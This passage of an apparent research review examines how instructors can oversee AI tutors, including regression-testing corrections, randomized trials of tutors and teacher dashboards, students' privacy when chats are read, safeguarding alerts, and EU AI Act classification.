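The researchers also surveyed students and analysed replies from 105 who had asked at least one question about the course content. About 72% found the model's answers helpful and 81% said the answers matched their questions well or perfectly, but the instructor was much less satisfied. Only 39% of the students trusted the answers without double-checking them, while about 32% did not. Of the 54 who wrote comments, around 30% liked getting a quick answer that the instructor later confirmed.

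The researchers conclude that students' trust depended on the instructor's verification. The comments support this for part of the class, but no group used the model without a reviewing instructor, so the survey can't show how much trust the review added. The 39% who don't double-check are most at risk from an error in the hours before the review.

### Testing that a correction lasts

A correction can stop working without anyone noticing. The instructor might add a rule about tone that conflicts with the one about multipliers, or the model's supplier might release a new version that responds differently to the same prompt. Software developers guard against this with regression tests. They keep a test case for each fault they have fixed, and rerun all the cases after every change.

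*FlexEval* (Christie, Moreau-Pernet and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool for testing educational chatbots after an update. It sends the updated system the opening of a conversation that once went wrong and collects the new reply. A short program can then check the reply for something definite, such as its length, while a language model grades qualities that are harder to define against a written rubric. The tool can also score finished chats from a live tutor, so developers can return to an earlier version if the new one performs poorly.

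To demonstrate the tool, Christie and colleagues sent five models conversation openings that had drawn harmful replies from older chatbots, then compared how readily the models agreed with harmful statements. The demonstration is not evidence that testing keeps a course tutor's corrections in place.

Lena's chat would make a good test case, along with a few similar questions to catch overcorrection:

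| Test question | Right multiplier |
|---|---|
| 95% interval for a mean, 12 values, standard deviation estimated from them | 2.20 |
| The same, but the exercise gives the population standard deviation | 1.96 |
| 90% interval, 12 values, estimated standard deviation | 1.80 |
| 95% interval, 200 values, estimated standard deviation | 1.97 |

A program that searches replies to the first question for "1.96" would wrongly fail a tutor that explains when 1.96 applies, so a person should read the failures. Each test also needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the tutor still gives 1.96 one time in ten, the chance of missing the problem is 90% with one run, 35% with ten and about 4% with thirty.

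Christie and colleagues advise developers to validate a model's grading before relying on it. At EPFL, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the same rating as the instructors in only 55% of cases, averaged over correctness, relevance and completeness. In 6.7% of cases, it marked an answer incorrect that the instructors had judged fully correct, and in 4% it did the opposite.

FlexEval requires some programming, and in 2024 its developers were still hoping to add an interface for teachers. An instructor can run a simpler test by keeping twenty questions in a document and pasting them into the tutor after each change. Repeating the test once a month can also reveal whether the vendor has changed the model. EPFL avoids such changes by running its own copy of the model. Taneja and colleagues specified a dated version of GPT-3.5, which gives similar protection until the vendor retires it.

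### Telling the students who got the wrong answer

Correcting the tutor doesn't help students who have already handed in their homework. Suppose the instructor searches the log and finds that 17 of the 40 students who asked about confidence intervals received the wrong multiplier. She could write to them: "On Sunday the course tutor told you to multiply by 1.96. You estimated the standard deviation from your data, so the right number is 2.20. You can resubmit the exercise until Friday." If she has already marked the work, she should check whether anyone lost points for following the tutor.

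A message to the whole class would also reach students her search missed and those who copied the number from a friend. The message needs to explain when 1.96 is right, or it will confuse the students who used that number correctly.

The instructor doesn't need to know who the 17 students are to send them a correction. Requests in Phung and colleagues' system were anonymous to the instructor, but the software still notified the right student. Developers could send a correction to every affected chat the same way. Neither the EPFL paper nor Furfaro and Mosciatti describe alerting students when an instructor corrects an answer they have already read.

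If an instructor deletes a faulty forum answer instead of commenting on it, a student who copied it an hour earlier may never learn what was wrong with it. A correction that takes up to 24 hours can also easily come too late, because questions on the EPFL forum peaked near homework and quiz deadlines.

### Changing the lecture and leaving the tutor alone

Chat data can also lead an instructor to change her own teaching. Spending ten minutes on the multiplier in the next lecture would also help students who never use the tutor. The tutor will still answer 1.96 that evening, but students who heard the explanation may be more likely to notice the mistake. The instructor will have to repeat the explanation for next year's students.

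Four of the 25 instructors Li and colleagues interviewed said they used chat logs to find out where students were struggling. At Georgia Tech, staff learned what a syllabus should contain from the questions students asked Jill Watson, and began to write clearer ones. They suggested this was a likely reason students asked fewer questions in summer 2019.

A later comparison suggested that the way staff introduced Jill Watson also mattered. When they introduced it as an AI teaching assistant, it was built to answer only 22 of the students' 60 questions. When they introduced it to the same students as a syllabus agent, it was built to answer 72 of 80. Clearer syllabi may also have helped, but we can't tell from the drop in questions. Because Jill Watson answered from the syllabus too, rewriting the syllabus could improve both the teaching and the tutor's answers.

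Georgia Tech is now building a system to return this kind of data to teachers routinely. *Evolution of A4L* (Thajchayapong, Carbonaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system gathers records from Jill Watson, other AI tools and the university's course software. A dashboard charts the number of questions over the term, and GPT-4o adds suggestions, such as meeting a student or sharing extra material. A peak may mean that students are confused or that an assignment is due. The AI is also designed to adapt when an instructor changes her teaching. The paper doesn't specify how a change in a lecture would alter the tutor's answers, and it reports no results from classes.

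In *Powering An Ecosystem Of Pedagogical AI Agents*, Theodora, Thajchayapong and Goel (2026) tested whether the system could handle the volume of data, and it processed more than 2.7 million requests in 21 successful test runs with real course data. The system keeps a protected original of each record and a second copy for analysis, in which codes replace students' identities. In some cases the software had also replaced the record's own ID number, so the two copies no longer matched. An instructor who finds a wrong answer in the second copy might be unable to trace it to the original chat or get a correction to the student who received it.

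## Does instructor oversight improve learning?

A search found no trial that randomly assigned classes to use an AI tutor with or without instructor oversight and then tested the students without AI, though one may exist. In such a trial, 40 statistics classes might use the same tutor. Instructors in 20 of them, chosen at random, could read the chats, use a dashboard and correct the tutor, while the tutor ran alone in the other 20. If all the students later sat the same exam, the difference in their scores would measure what oversight adds.

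A trial of oversight has to randomize whole classes, because a corrected handout or an extra ten minutes of lecture reaches everyone in a course. Every class also needs the tutor, because comparing an overseen tutor with no tutor can't separate the effect of the oversight from the effect of the tutor. The LearnLM trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* couldn't separate them either, because a person approved every AI message.

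Oversight could raise scores in three ways. Students may get fewer wrong answers from the tutor. Teachers may spend more of their time with the students who need help. And students may use the tutor more, or in ways that teach them more, such as asking for a hint instead of a solution. An instructor can succeed at one of these and still see no change in exam results, for example by correcting every mistake in a tutor that students don't use.

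### Tools that instructors designed themselves

The randomised trial closest to this question is by Li and colleagues, who studied 55 classes at 19 universities between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The classes covered subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. Each instructor proposed an AI tool for the course, and the researchers randomly assigned the class to get it immediately or a term later. They compared each class's exam results with those of the same instructor's earlier classes. Students took the exams in person, under supervision strict enough to rule out AI use.

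Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (SD) more in the classes with the new tools (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). A second estimate of 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51) is probably safer because it uses class averages, which include every student. The first estimate uses individual scores, which in the AI classes came only from students who agreed to share them, about 79% in an average class. If weaker students agreed less often, the first estimate would be too high.

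Neither figure measures the effect of oversight, because the comparison classes had no tool of this kind and the gain includes everything the tools did. The 33 types of tool included practice exams, simulated clients and syllabus guides as well as tutors, and the trial was too small to tell which of them worked. Instructors in both groups got the same training and technical help, so that can't explain the gain. Reading the chats probably doesn't explain much of it either, since only four of the 25 instructors interviewed mentioned using the logs this way.

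Checking was still needed even with the instructors involved. Of the 1,157 students who suggested improvements, 10.5% wanted more accurate answers and about 20% wanted a closer fit with the course.

### Better-targeted help: the Lumilo glasses

The best evidence that showing teachers live data can raise scores comes from an experiment reported in 2018, before today's AI tutors. Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University tested Lumilo, mixed-reality glasses that show teachers symbols above students' heads while a class works on rule-based maths software. The experiment involved 286 middle-school students in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers.

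In some classes in the experiment, the teacher wore glasses that showed the full set of signals about students' learning and behaviour. In others, the glasses showed only basic information, and in the rest the teacher had no glasses. Students learned more with the full version than in either of the other conditions. This comparison comes close to the ideal one because all the students used the same kind of software, although it was a rule-based program rather than a chatbot.

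The glasses seem to have changed whom the teachers helped. According to Tes, a British education magazine, teachers with the data spent more of their time on students who had started with lower scores, and the gap between stronger and weaker students narrowed. But Jin and colleagues found that some teachers using a live dashboard with MATHia still went back to the same students, so live data doesn't always have this effect.

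Another possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that students worked harder because they knew the teacher was watching. Students were less likely to game the software, for instance by clicking through hints, even when the glasses showed the teacher only basic data. With an AI tutor, knowing that the teacher is watching could instead lead some students to use another chatbot.

The result also comes from only about six classes per condition. Students in a class share a teacher and a mood, so 286 students in 18 classes give much less information than 286 students taught separately. The glasses, like Tutti, relied on software that marks every step right or wrong, but chats don't provide those marks. If a language model's wrong label sends a teacher to the wrong desk, that teacher may do less good than one who just walks around the room.

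The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES) is funding a successor, Lumilo 2, which will also work with rule-based tutoring software. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a grant of almost $2 million to build and pilot it by June 2027.

The evidence for dashboards in general is weaker. In *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (2024), Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no good evidence that dashboards raise achievement. Most effects were small or negligible. Many studies compared people who used a dashboard with people who didn't, and the users may have done better because they were more motivated. Design may be part of the problem. The Hechinger Report describes screens so full of coloured bars, dots and lines that a teacher has to look and click around to take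 them in, whereas teachers wearing Lumilo saw each signal above the student it was about.

### Lower grades at Maryland

Instructors at the University of Maryland could oversee a course tutor in several ways, and grades fell. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) describes a randomised trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in fall 2025. The tutor, which ran on GPT-4o, answered from materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could set it to answer directly or to guide students towards the answer, and could adapt their teaching to the kinds of question students asked. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose whose classes would have the tutor.

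Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor, and recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments was 0.90 SD lower. Students also viewed fewer course pages and were active on fewer days. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, those whose parents hadn't been to college. Across all the courses in the trial, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard (P < 0.10). The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD figure for grades.

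Only about 15% of the students who had access used the tutor, and 40% of those had just one session, so only about 9% came back. If using the tutor had caused the whole fall in grades, users' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The same calculation for participation gives six SD, which is hardly possible. Something other than use of the tutor must therefore have caused most of the decline.

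Merely offering the tutor may have changed students' behaviour. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary, notes that grades fell even among students who never opened the tutor. It suggests that a chatbot inside the course makes AI seem more acceptable. Students might then have done more of their work with ChatGPT, where neither the instructor nor the researchers could see it.

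The other possibility is that the instructors in the two groups differed. Final grades depend partly on how strictly an instructor marks, and recorded participation depends on how many quizzes and discussions she sets. With only thirty instructors, chance could easily have put a few more strict markers in one group. A common exam would have removed much of this doubt. Li and colleagues used exams that differed between courses, but compared each instructor's classes with her own earlier ones.

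*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) makes the fullest case against the result. Bartanen, an education professor, praises the trial's ambition but calls many of its main claims unsupported at best. He would expect a tool that so few students used to have no measurable effect, and he finds a large negative effect implausible. The university is also cautious and has put off a wider release. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the provost, who commissioned the study and is one of its authors, told Inside Higher Ed that there were no clear findings.

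### What the Maryland instructors did with their controls

Instructors could have seen how little students used the tutor from a weekly email of usage statistics, but there is little evidence that they actively managed it. The tutor answered directly unless an instructor switched it to guiding mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term.

Most of these instructors also had few student questions to learn from. Use was concentrated in one or two science and technology courses, mostly around exam dates, and Bartanen reports essentially no use in most of the others. An instructor who opened her log in week five to plan a lecture might have found a handful of requests from three or four of her 80 students, which would be a poor guide to what the whole class understood.

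Students who did use the tutor mostly wanted information, explanations or solutions, which made up about 74% of requests. Another 11% were for practice or test preparation. Only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work, or about 24 of the term's 3,460 requests, using the commentary's total. An instructor who saw this pattern could have switched the tutor to the guiding mode or asked students to paste in their own attempt first.

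Li and colleagues argue that their trial succeeded where others had failed because instructors designed the tools. The Maryland results fit this idea, since most instructors there left a ready-made tool on its default setting. But the two trials also differed in their students, subjects, outcomes and types of tool, so comparing them can't show that the instructors' involvement caused the different results.

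### Can instructors prevent overreliance?

The mode setting matters because students can over-rely on the AI, letting it do the thinking that the exercise was meant to make them do. In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse than other students on a later exam without it. Students who used a version limited to tutor-style guidance did not do worse.

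*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider review of the 20 studies with strong causal evidence in a Stanford collection of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Students did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools with built-in teaching rules, such as giving steps instead of answers, looked more promising than general chatbots. Many of the experiments were short, sometimes a single 20-minute session, and none of the high-quality ones tested students in US schools.

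Instructors who restrict an AI tutor may make it less effective. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an exam with money at stake. One group had only the book, another could use an AI tutor after reading alone for a while, and a third could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and the group with unrestricted access scored significantly higher than the group that had to read first.

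These findings are compatible. Bastani's students could have the AI solve their exercises, while Fischer's were trying to understand a text for a test they would be paid to do well on, so they had little reason to let the AI do the work. But Fischer's result suggests that oversight can also impede learning, because a rule that most teachers would find sensible held students back. An instructor who teaches more than one section could compare test results with and without such a rule.

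None of these experiments tested whether an instructor who watches the chats can spot overreliance and stop it. *ClassAid*'s instructor did both with the student she put into silent mode, but that deployment had no comparison group.

### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

The Maryland tutor was optional. Students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, had time set aside for practice and could open an AI tutor with one click, but still seldom used it to discuss maths. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in 18 middle schools there from 2024 to 2026. In one or two randomly chosen grades at each school, students who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial lessons. A teacher or specialist led each group of about four to eight students. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which in most schools included some practice software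 without a chatbot.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year. The estimate was near zero in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second, when students practised more, but the difference between the years could be due to chance. For students who stayed in the programme throughout the second year, the implied gain is 0.14 SD. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focuses on this figure in his blog post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The figure could be too high because the calculation assumes that students who left the programme kept none of its benefits.

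The gain with Khanmigo was about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used the time best, so practice alone could explain the gain. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, concludes that the tutor added nothing, but the data don't establish that. The hourly figure has a wide margin of error, roughly from zero to 0.015, and no group had the same practice without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low say they can't rule out some contribution from the tutor.

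Their records of 563 students in the second year are a more direct reason to doubt that it did much. Almost every student (96%) used Khanmigo at some point, but the typical (median) student wrote to it on just one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where she made a mistake. Most of the messages contained little maths.

| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share | Example (paraphrased from the study) |
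|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to its question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Little effort | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

A bare answer such as "6 x 8" can be appropriate, because Khanmigo asks short questions. The low rate of help after mistakes is more concerning, although in a group of six a student could also ask the teacher, and the chat records wouldn't show that.

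On 29 January 2026 Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, easier to reach by having it open by default shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

### Would a dashboard have shown the problem?

The records that revealed this pattern could have fed a dashboard, but a teacher would have noticed the problem only if the dashboard showed how often students made a mistake and didn't ask for help. Simpler usage figures can look healthy, such as the average of about 2.7 chats a week among students still in the remedial programme in the second year, or a display showing that 96% of the class has used the tutor. Counting the mistakes after which students didn't ask for help requires matching the messages to the exercise records. A teacher with six students could act on a list of those mistakes the same afternoon.

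The Tennessee teachers could follow students' progress on a Khan Academy dashboard. The trial's registration, *AI-Powered Tutoring* (Oreopoulos, 2026), also provided for mandatory teacher training, a district project manager and field visits. The main text of *One Click Away* doesn't report how teachers used the dashboard, so it can't show whether they noticed the low use or tried to change it.

If teachers did try, they had more success with practice than with conversation. Students still in the programme practised for 42 minutes a week in fall 2025 and 48 minutes a week the following spring, but their chats stayed at about 2.6 a week. A dashboard that highlights minutes and skills gives teachers a reason to push for more of both, and that may have been the right priority. Students who mastered more skills gained more on the test, but those who chatted more did no better once the researchers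 accounted for skills. This comparison isn't randomised, but it gives teachers no reason to encourage more chats.

A study of a reading tutor for younger children shows how hard it can be to raise use. Stanford researchers worked with two school districts where pupils were supposed to spend two 30-minute sessions a week on the same AI platform. Pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Oreopoulos and Low report that human tutors who encouraged the children raised use but not achievement. This doesn't prove that encouragement is useless. A researcher on the study told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that the children never came close to using the tutor enough to find out whether it worked.

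Another experiment in Hamilton County compared practice software with and without AI help, which the Khanmigo trial couldn't do. The experiment, described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to the two versions. Students with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they got a larger share of them right. Fewer attempts could offset the higher accuracy, so results on a test a week later matter more. Oreopoulos and Low describe a companion experiment in the district in which the effect on such a test was positive but small and uncertain. An instructor who watched only accuracy on a dashboard would have thought the AI group was clearly ahead.

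Khan Academy has since changed the design again so that Khanmigo appears when a student gets a problem wrong. Khan told Barshay he plans to give students credit for reworking a mistake with its help. A teacher could make a similar rule without new software by asking students to explain one corrected mistake at the end of each lesson.

### Goblins: teachers choose the problems

Use was higher in a study where teachers chose what students worked on. Goblins is a maths practice website with an AI tutor that students can use by typing, talking or drawing. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on its use by 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, in 2025–26. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, was also a researcher on this study. Teachers assigned the problems and could upload their own. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, or more than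 50 over the year.

Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end maths test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equates this to about three extra months of learning.

The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference. Students who finish two problems a week may be more motivated than classmates with the same earlier scores. How much a student used Goblins also depended partly on her teacher. Teachers were encouraged to use it with struggling students, but some assigned it to everyone and others skipped it. A teacher who picks suitable problems every week may well be better organised in other ways, so her students might have gained as much from a worksheet. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

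The study also can't show that teachers' control raised use. Liu credits the cartoon avatar of the teacher, which could talk with students in several languages. Two problems a week is also a low bar. Only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more usual recommendation for educational software. Still, any instructor can try assigning work as a form of oversight, and it takes far less time than reading chats. A trial could give every class Goblins and randomly assign either the teacher or the software to pick the problems.

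### Where these studies fit in the wider evidence

Research on AI in schools is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE counted 52 papers with causal evidence in its updated November 2026 review, up from 20 in the March edition. Five of the new papers tested tools for students in US schools, while the March edition included none that did. The reviewers warn against generalizing the findings to US schools as a whole.

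The update covers work published up to June 2026, so it doesn't include the Khanmigo trial, the Maryland trial or the Goblins study. The Khanmigo trial adds two full school years of data to a field with many short experiments.

The review divides AI tools into those for students and those for educators, but an AI tutor with a teacher's dashboard is both. In trials of the tutor, every teacher who has it usually gets the dashboard too, as in Tennessee, and studies of the dashboard usually measure whether teachers like it. This may be one reason why trials that test the two separately are so hard to find.

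Fesler and colleagues found that AI feedback to human tutors can improve both teaching and results, especially for less experienced tutors. This is the most encouraging evidence that oversight can help teachers teach, but it comes from tools that coach tutors. A summary of a student's chats may not have the same effect.

### Fewer errors: how much could correction add?

None of these studies measured whether catching a tutor's errors raises exam scores. A rough calculation suggests that in many courses the average gain would be too small to detect. In the hypothetical statistics course with 300 students and a two-hour weekly review, the tutor makes 288 errors over a 12-week term, and the instructor catches about 130 of them.

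If each error would have cost the student one mark out of 100 in the exam, and a prompt correction saves the whole mark, the class gains 130 marks, or 0.43 per student. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 marks, that is about 0.03 SD. The 18-school trial of Khanmigo could measure the tool's effect over a year only to within about 0.07 SD either way.

How much oversight helps depends on how often the tutor is wrong. In the Wollongong law course in 2023, 40% to 54% of chats about short scenarios contained inaccurate or misleading feedback. At that rate, the statistics students would have 120 to 162 faulty chats a week instead of 24 wrong replies. An instructor who still caught the same share would add 0.14 to 0.19 SD, as much as many successful teaching programmes. This would take her far more than two hours a week, and she would probably do better to replace the tutor.

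One mark per error could be too high or too low an estimate. Many students will come across the right answer elsewhere before the exam. But an error about a basic idea can lead to mistakes in whatever depends on it, which may be one reason learners did so badly on practice problems with Li and Song's faulty statistics chatbot.

The class average also doesn't show how unevenly errors affect students. If the exam has a ten-mark question on confidence intervals, Lena and the 16 classmates who learned the wrong multiplier could each lose several marks on it, while the error would not affect the other 283 students. Correcting the error might save each of the 17 five marks but would raise the class average by less than a third of a mark.

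## What do privacy and the law require of instructors who read student chats?

Lena's instructor has to search the whole class's chats to find the 17 students who got the wrong multiplier. While searching, she may learn that one student is repeating the course and that another still can't calculate a mean. Students who expect her to read their chats may avoid embarrassing questions, or take them to another chatbot, whose answers she can't see or correct.

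### What students say about monitoring

Students object to some kinds of monitoring much more than others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 secondary students in China what information about them an AI maths tutor may use. About three-quarters would let it use their solving steps (74.5%) and frequent mistakes (73%). Only 55% would let it use how long they had been stuck, and 35% whether they were paying attention. They might have been less willing if asked what a teacher may read.

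An AI coach may deal with stress and personal doubts as well as technical problems. In *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (Qadir, Attique and colleagues, 2026), about 65% of the engineering students and five of the seven faculty members surveyed wanted chats with such a coach kept fully private from instructors. Privacy seems less pressing when nobody asks about it directly. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), only four of 36 students raised privacy as a problem with the chatbot, while 21 mentioned doubts about accuracy.

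Cameras and sensors provoke stronger reactions. University students in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) said software that detected their attention or emotions would make them think about how they looked instead of what they were learning. School students in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) also described AI monitoring as added pressure. Some of their teachers thought it could motivate students, and one said students' fear would depend on whether they trusted the teacher.

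### What students do when the teacher can see

These are all stated attitudes, which often differ from behaviour. Mennens, Becker and colleagues (2025) measured behaviour in *I Care That You Don't Share*. They gave students a short assignment and an optional AI helper, and told a random half that their teacher would be able to see the chat and the other half that it would stay private.

| Experiment | Participants | Messages per student, private chat | Messages per student, visible chat | Difference |
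|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, business problem | 110 | 7.30 | 6.25 | −14% |
| Business class, reflection on own performance | 1,128 | 0.56 | 0.36 | −36% |
| Entrepreneurship class, start-up exercise | 247 | 0.62 | 0.18 | −71% |

The percentages for the two classes look large partly because students wrote so little. In the business class, making chats visible to the teacher reduced the total by one message for every five students, and at least 44% of students with a private chat sent nothing. Still, visibility reduced messages in all three experiments. Students in the business class worried more about the teacher's judgement when the chat was visible, but this worry explained only a small part of the difference. In the entrepreneurship class, the effect was strong among students who generally focus on avoiding mistakes and unclear among the rest.

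The teacher's reputation can change how students respond to being visible. In an online experiment with 312 students from the UK and the US, Mennens and colleagues showed participants invented reviews of a professor. When the reviews described a kind and fair person, participants wrote more if the professor could see the chat. This effect came from the American participants, perhaps because they wanted to show their effort. Visibility made no difference to the British participants. The researchers hadn't predicted the national difference, so it needs another test. Still, the result fits the experienced teacher's remark about trust.

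Students who send fewer messages don't necessarily learn less. The researchers found no consistent difference in the quality of students' questions or work. In a further experiment with 87 students, those whose chats were visible to the teacher produced higher-rated ideas, and one said the teacher's access had encouraged independent thinking. But the longest of these assignments took 40 minutes. Over a term, students might get used to having their chats read, or they might stop using the tutor after one awkward conversation with the teacher. The experiments also counted only messages to the chatbot provided, so they don't measure how many students would switch to another one.

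### Four ways to limit what the instructor sees

An instructor doesn't have to choose between reading everything and reading nothing, but each compromise hides some of the tutor's mistakes.

| What the instructor sees | What the student keeps private | Tutor errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Class totals only | Her name and her words, unless the group is small | Nearly all, since a count of questions is the same whether the answers were right or wrong |
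| A summary of each session | Her exact words, but not her difficulties | Errors that the summary omits or repeats |
| Transcripts opened for a stated reason | Everything, until someone has a reason | Errors in chats that look normal, such as Lena's |
| Whatever the student shares | Anything she withholds | Errors she didn't notice, and those in chats that embarrass her |

MRDash takes the second approach, and the eight students who tried it raised some unexpected concerns. One didn't want instructors to know how many questions the student had asked, in case the number seemed too high, though many dashboards treat this count as harmless. Another wanted to keep immature ideas and wrong hypotheses private, though instructors need to see these to find misconceptions. A third told Ma and colleagues that using the summaries to accuse students of plagiarism would make students less willing to use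 AI tools and set them against their teachers.

An instructor at the same workshop suggested letting students decide how much of their chats instructors can see. This respects students' wishes but is a poor way to check the tutor. Lena was satisfied with her answer, so she would have had no reason to share it.

A better arrangement would separate checking the tutor from helping students. To check the tutor, the instructor could read a random sample of whole transcripts with the names removed. To help students, she could use named summaries, and open a named transcript only after recording why. She may still recognise a student's way of writing, but removing names usually keeps her from linking a transcript to someone whose work she will soon mark.

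She should also tell students what she does. A statement such as "I read about 15 chats a week, without names, to check the tutor's answers" is easier to accept than a privacy notice that allows staff to access all data. Mennens and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation, although they haven't tested whether it brings the lost questions back.

### How class totals can identify a student

Totals protect students less than they appear to, because an instructor already knows a lot about her class. Suppose a dashboard hides any count below five and shows that 23 students asked about resitting the exam, 12 in the Monday group and 10 in the Tuesday group. It hides the count for the Wednesday group, the only other one, but the instructor can subtract and find that one student there asked. If only one Wednesday student failed the last test, the instructor can guess who it was.

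Comparing counts from different dates can have the same effect. If the total rises from 22 to 23 in the week when one student joins the course, the newcomer probably asked. A large group doesn't protect students either if everyone in it did the same thing. An instructor who reads "All 14 students in this group requested a full solution" learns that each of the 14 did so.

Developers can reduce the risk by hiding a second count whenever subtraction would reveal a hidden one, and by limiting how finely instructors can filter. They can also add random noise to each count, commonly through differential privacy, which limits how much any one student's data can change the probability of any published result. At a typical setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That much noise hardly matters when 40 students out of 300 asked about confidence intervals, but it makes a count of two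 in a seminar of eight nearly useless. In small classes, counts accurate enough to be useful therefore protect privacy poorly, and instructors may do better to talk to the students.

### When a student is in distress

A student may start with a maths problem and go on to describe being bullied. In *When Learning Signals Become Safety Signals*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose "bounded confidentiality", under which ordinary tutoring stays private unless the student chooses to share it, but signs of serious harm go to an accountable adult. They argue that full access for parents would put children under surveillance when they ask for help, while complete secrecy would leave a child in danger without support. This is a position paper, so it can't show whether children would understand or accept these limits on privacy.

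Under the English Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, the product should alert the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff in charge of child protection. The school has to enter this person's contact details before the product goes live. The signs to look for include mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help" and sudden spikes in night-time use. The product should also direct the student to human help.

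High-risk alerts should arrive "within an agreed timescale", so the supplier and the school decide how quickly. If a pupil writes at 11 p.m. on Sunday, the lead might not read the alert until 8 a.m. on Monday. The tutor's reply therefore has to give a crisis number immediately, and pupils should know that no one at school is watching overnight. The school also needs a deputy to cover holidays and should occasionally send a test message to check that alerts arrive.

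The standards set no limit on false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one pupil in 1,000 each school day, a school of 1,000 pupils will get about 190 false alarms a year. If four pupils a year write something that calls for urgent help, the lead will see roughly 48 false alarms for every real one, and may start to skim the alerts. Night-time use is an especially weak sign, since half a class may be working late before a deadline.

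A false alarm can also hurt the pupil. A boy who asks about depression for an essay may have to explain himself to three adults, and will probably be more careful about what he types next time. Even a correct alert can do harm if staff phone home first and the danger is at home. Missing a pupil at risk may do more harm than having no monitor, because staff who trust the software may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the pupil is fine.

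The course instructor usually shouldn't be the first to receive these alerts, because instructors are rarely trained to handle them and students may not want the person who marks their work to know. But an instructor who finds a worrying message while checking the tutor's answers needs to pass it on the same day, so the safeguarding lead must be able to trace the student even when names are removed from the sampled chats.

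### The EU: an ordinary tutor is probably not high-risk

The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems and places its strictest duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Annex III, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admission or placement, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating during tests.

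The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude from the high-risk category tutoring systems that give students feedback and learning analytics that show teachers how students are progressing. The classification depends on whether the output counts towards a grade or a similar decision. For example, the draft treats a learning assistant as high-risk if it writes a report on each student after every unit and the teacher uses the reports to help decide grades. An instructor can use a dashboard's summaries to plan a lecture without making the system high-risk, but it probably is high-risk if the vendor also intends its "overreliance" label to count towards a participation mark. Checking homework for copying doesn't fall under the high-risk category for detecting cheating, which covers only tests.

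This reading is open to dispute. Annex III also mentions evaluations that steer a student's learning, and a tutor that picks the next exercise arguably does this. The European Commission published its guidelines as a draft for consultation in May 2026, and a court could take a broader view.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change its classification. An AI that proposes exam grades is still high-risk even if an instructor approves each one. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the overseer can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.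 Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, applies them to education uses from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. State schools may well count as public authorities.

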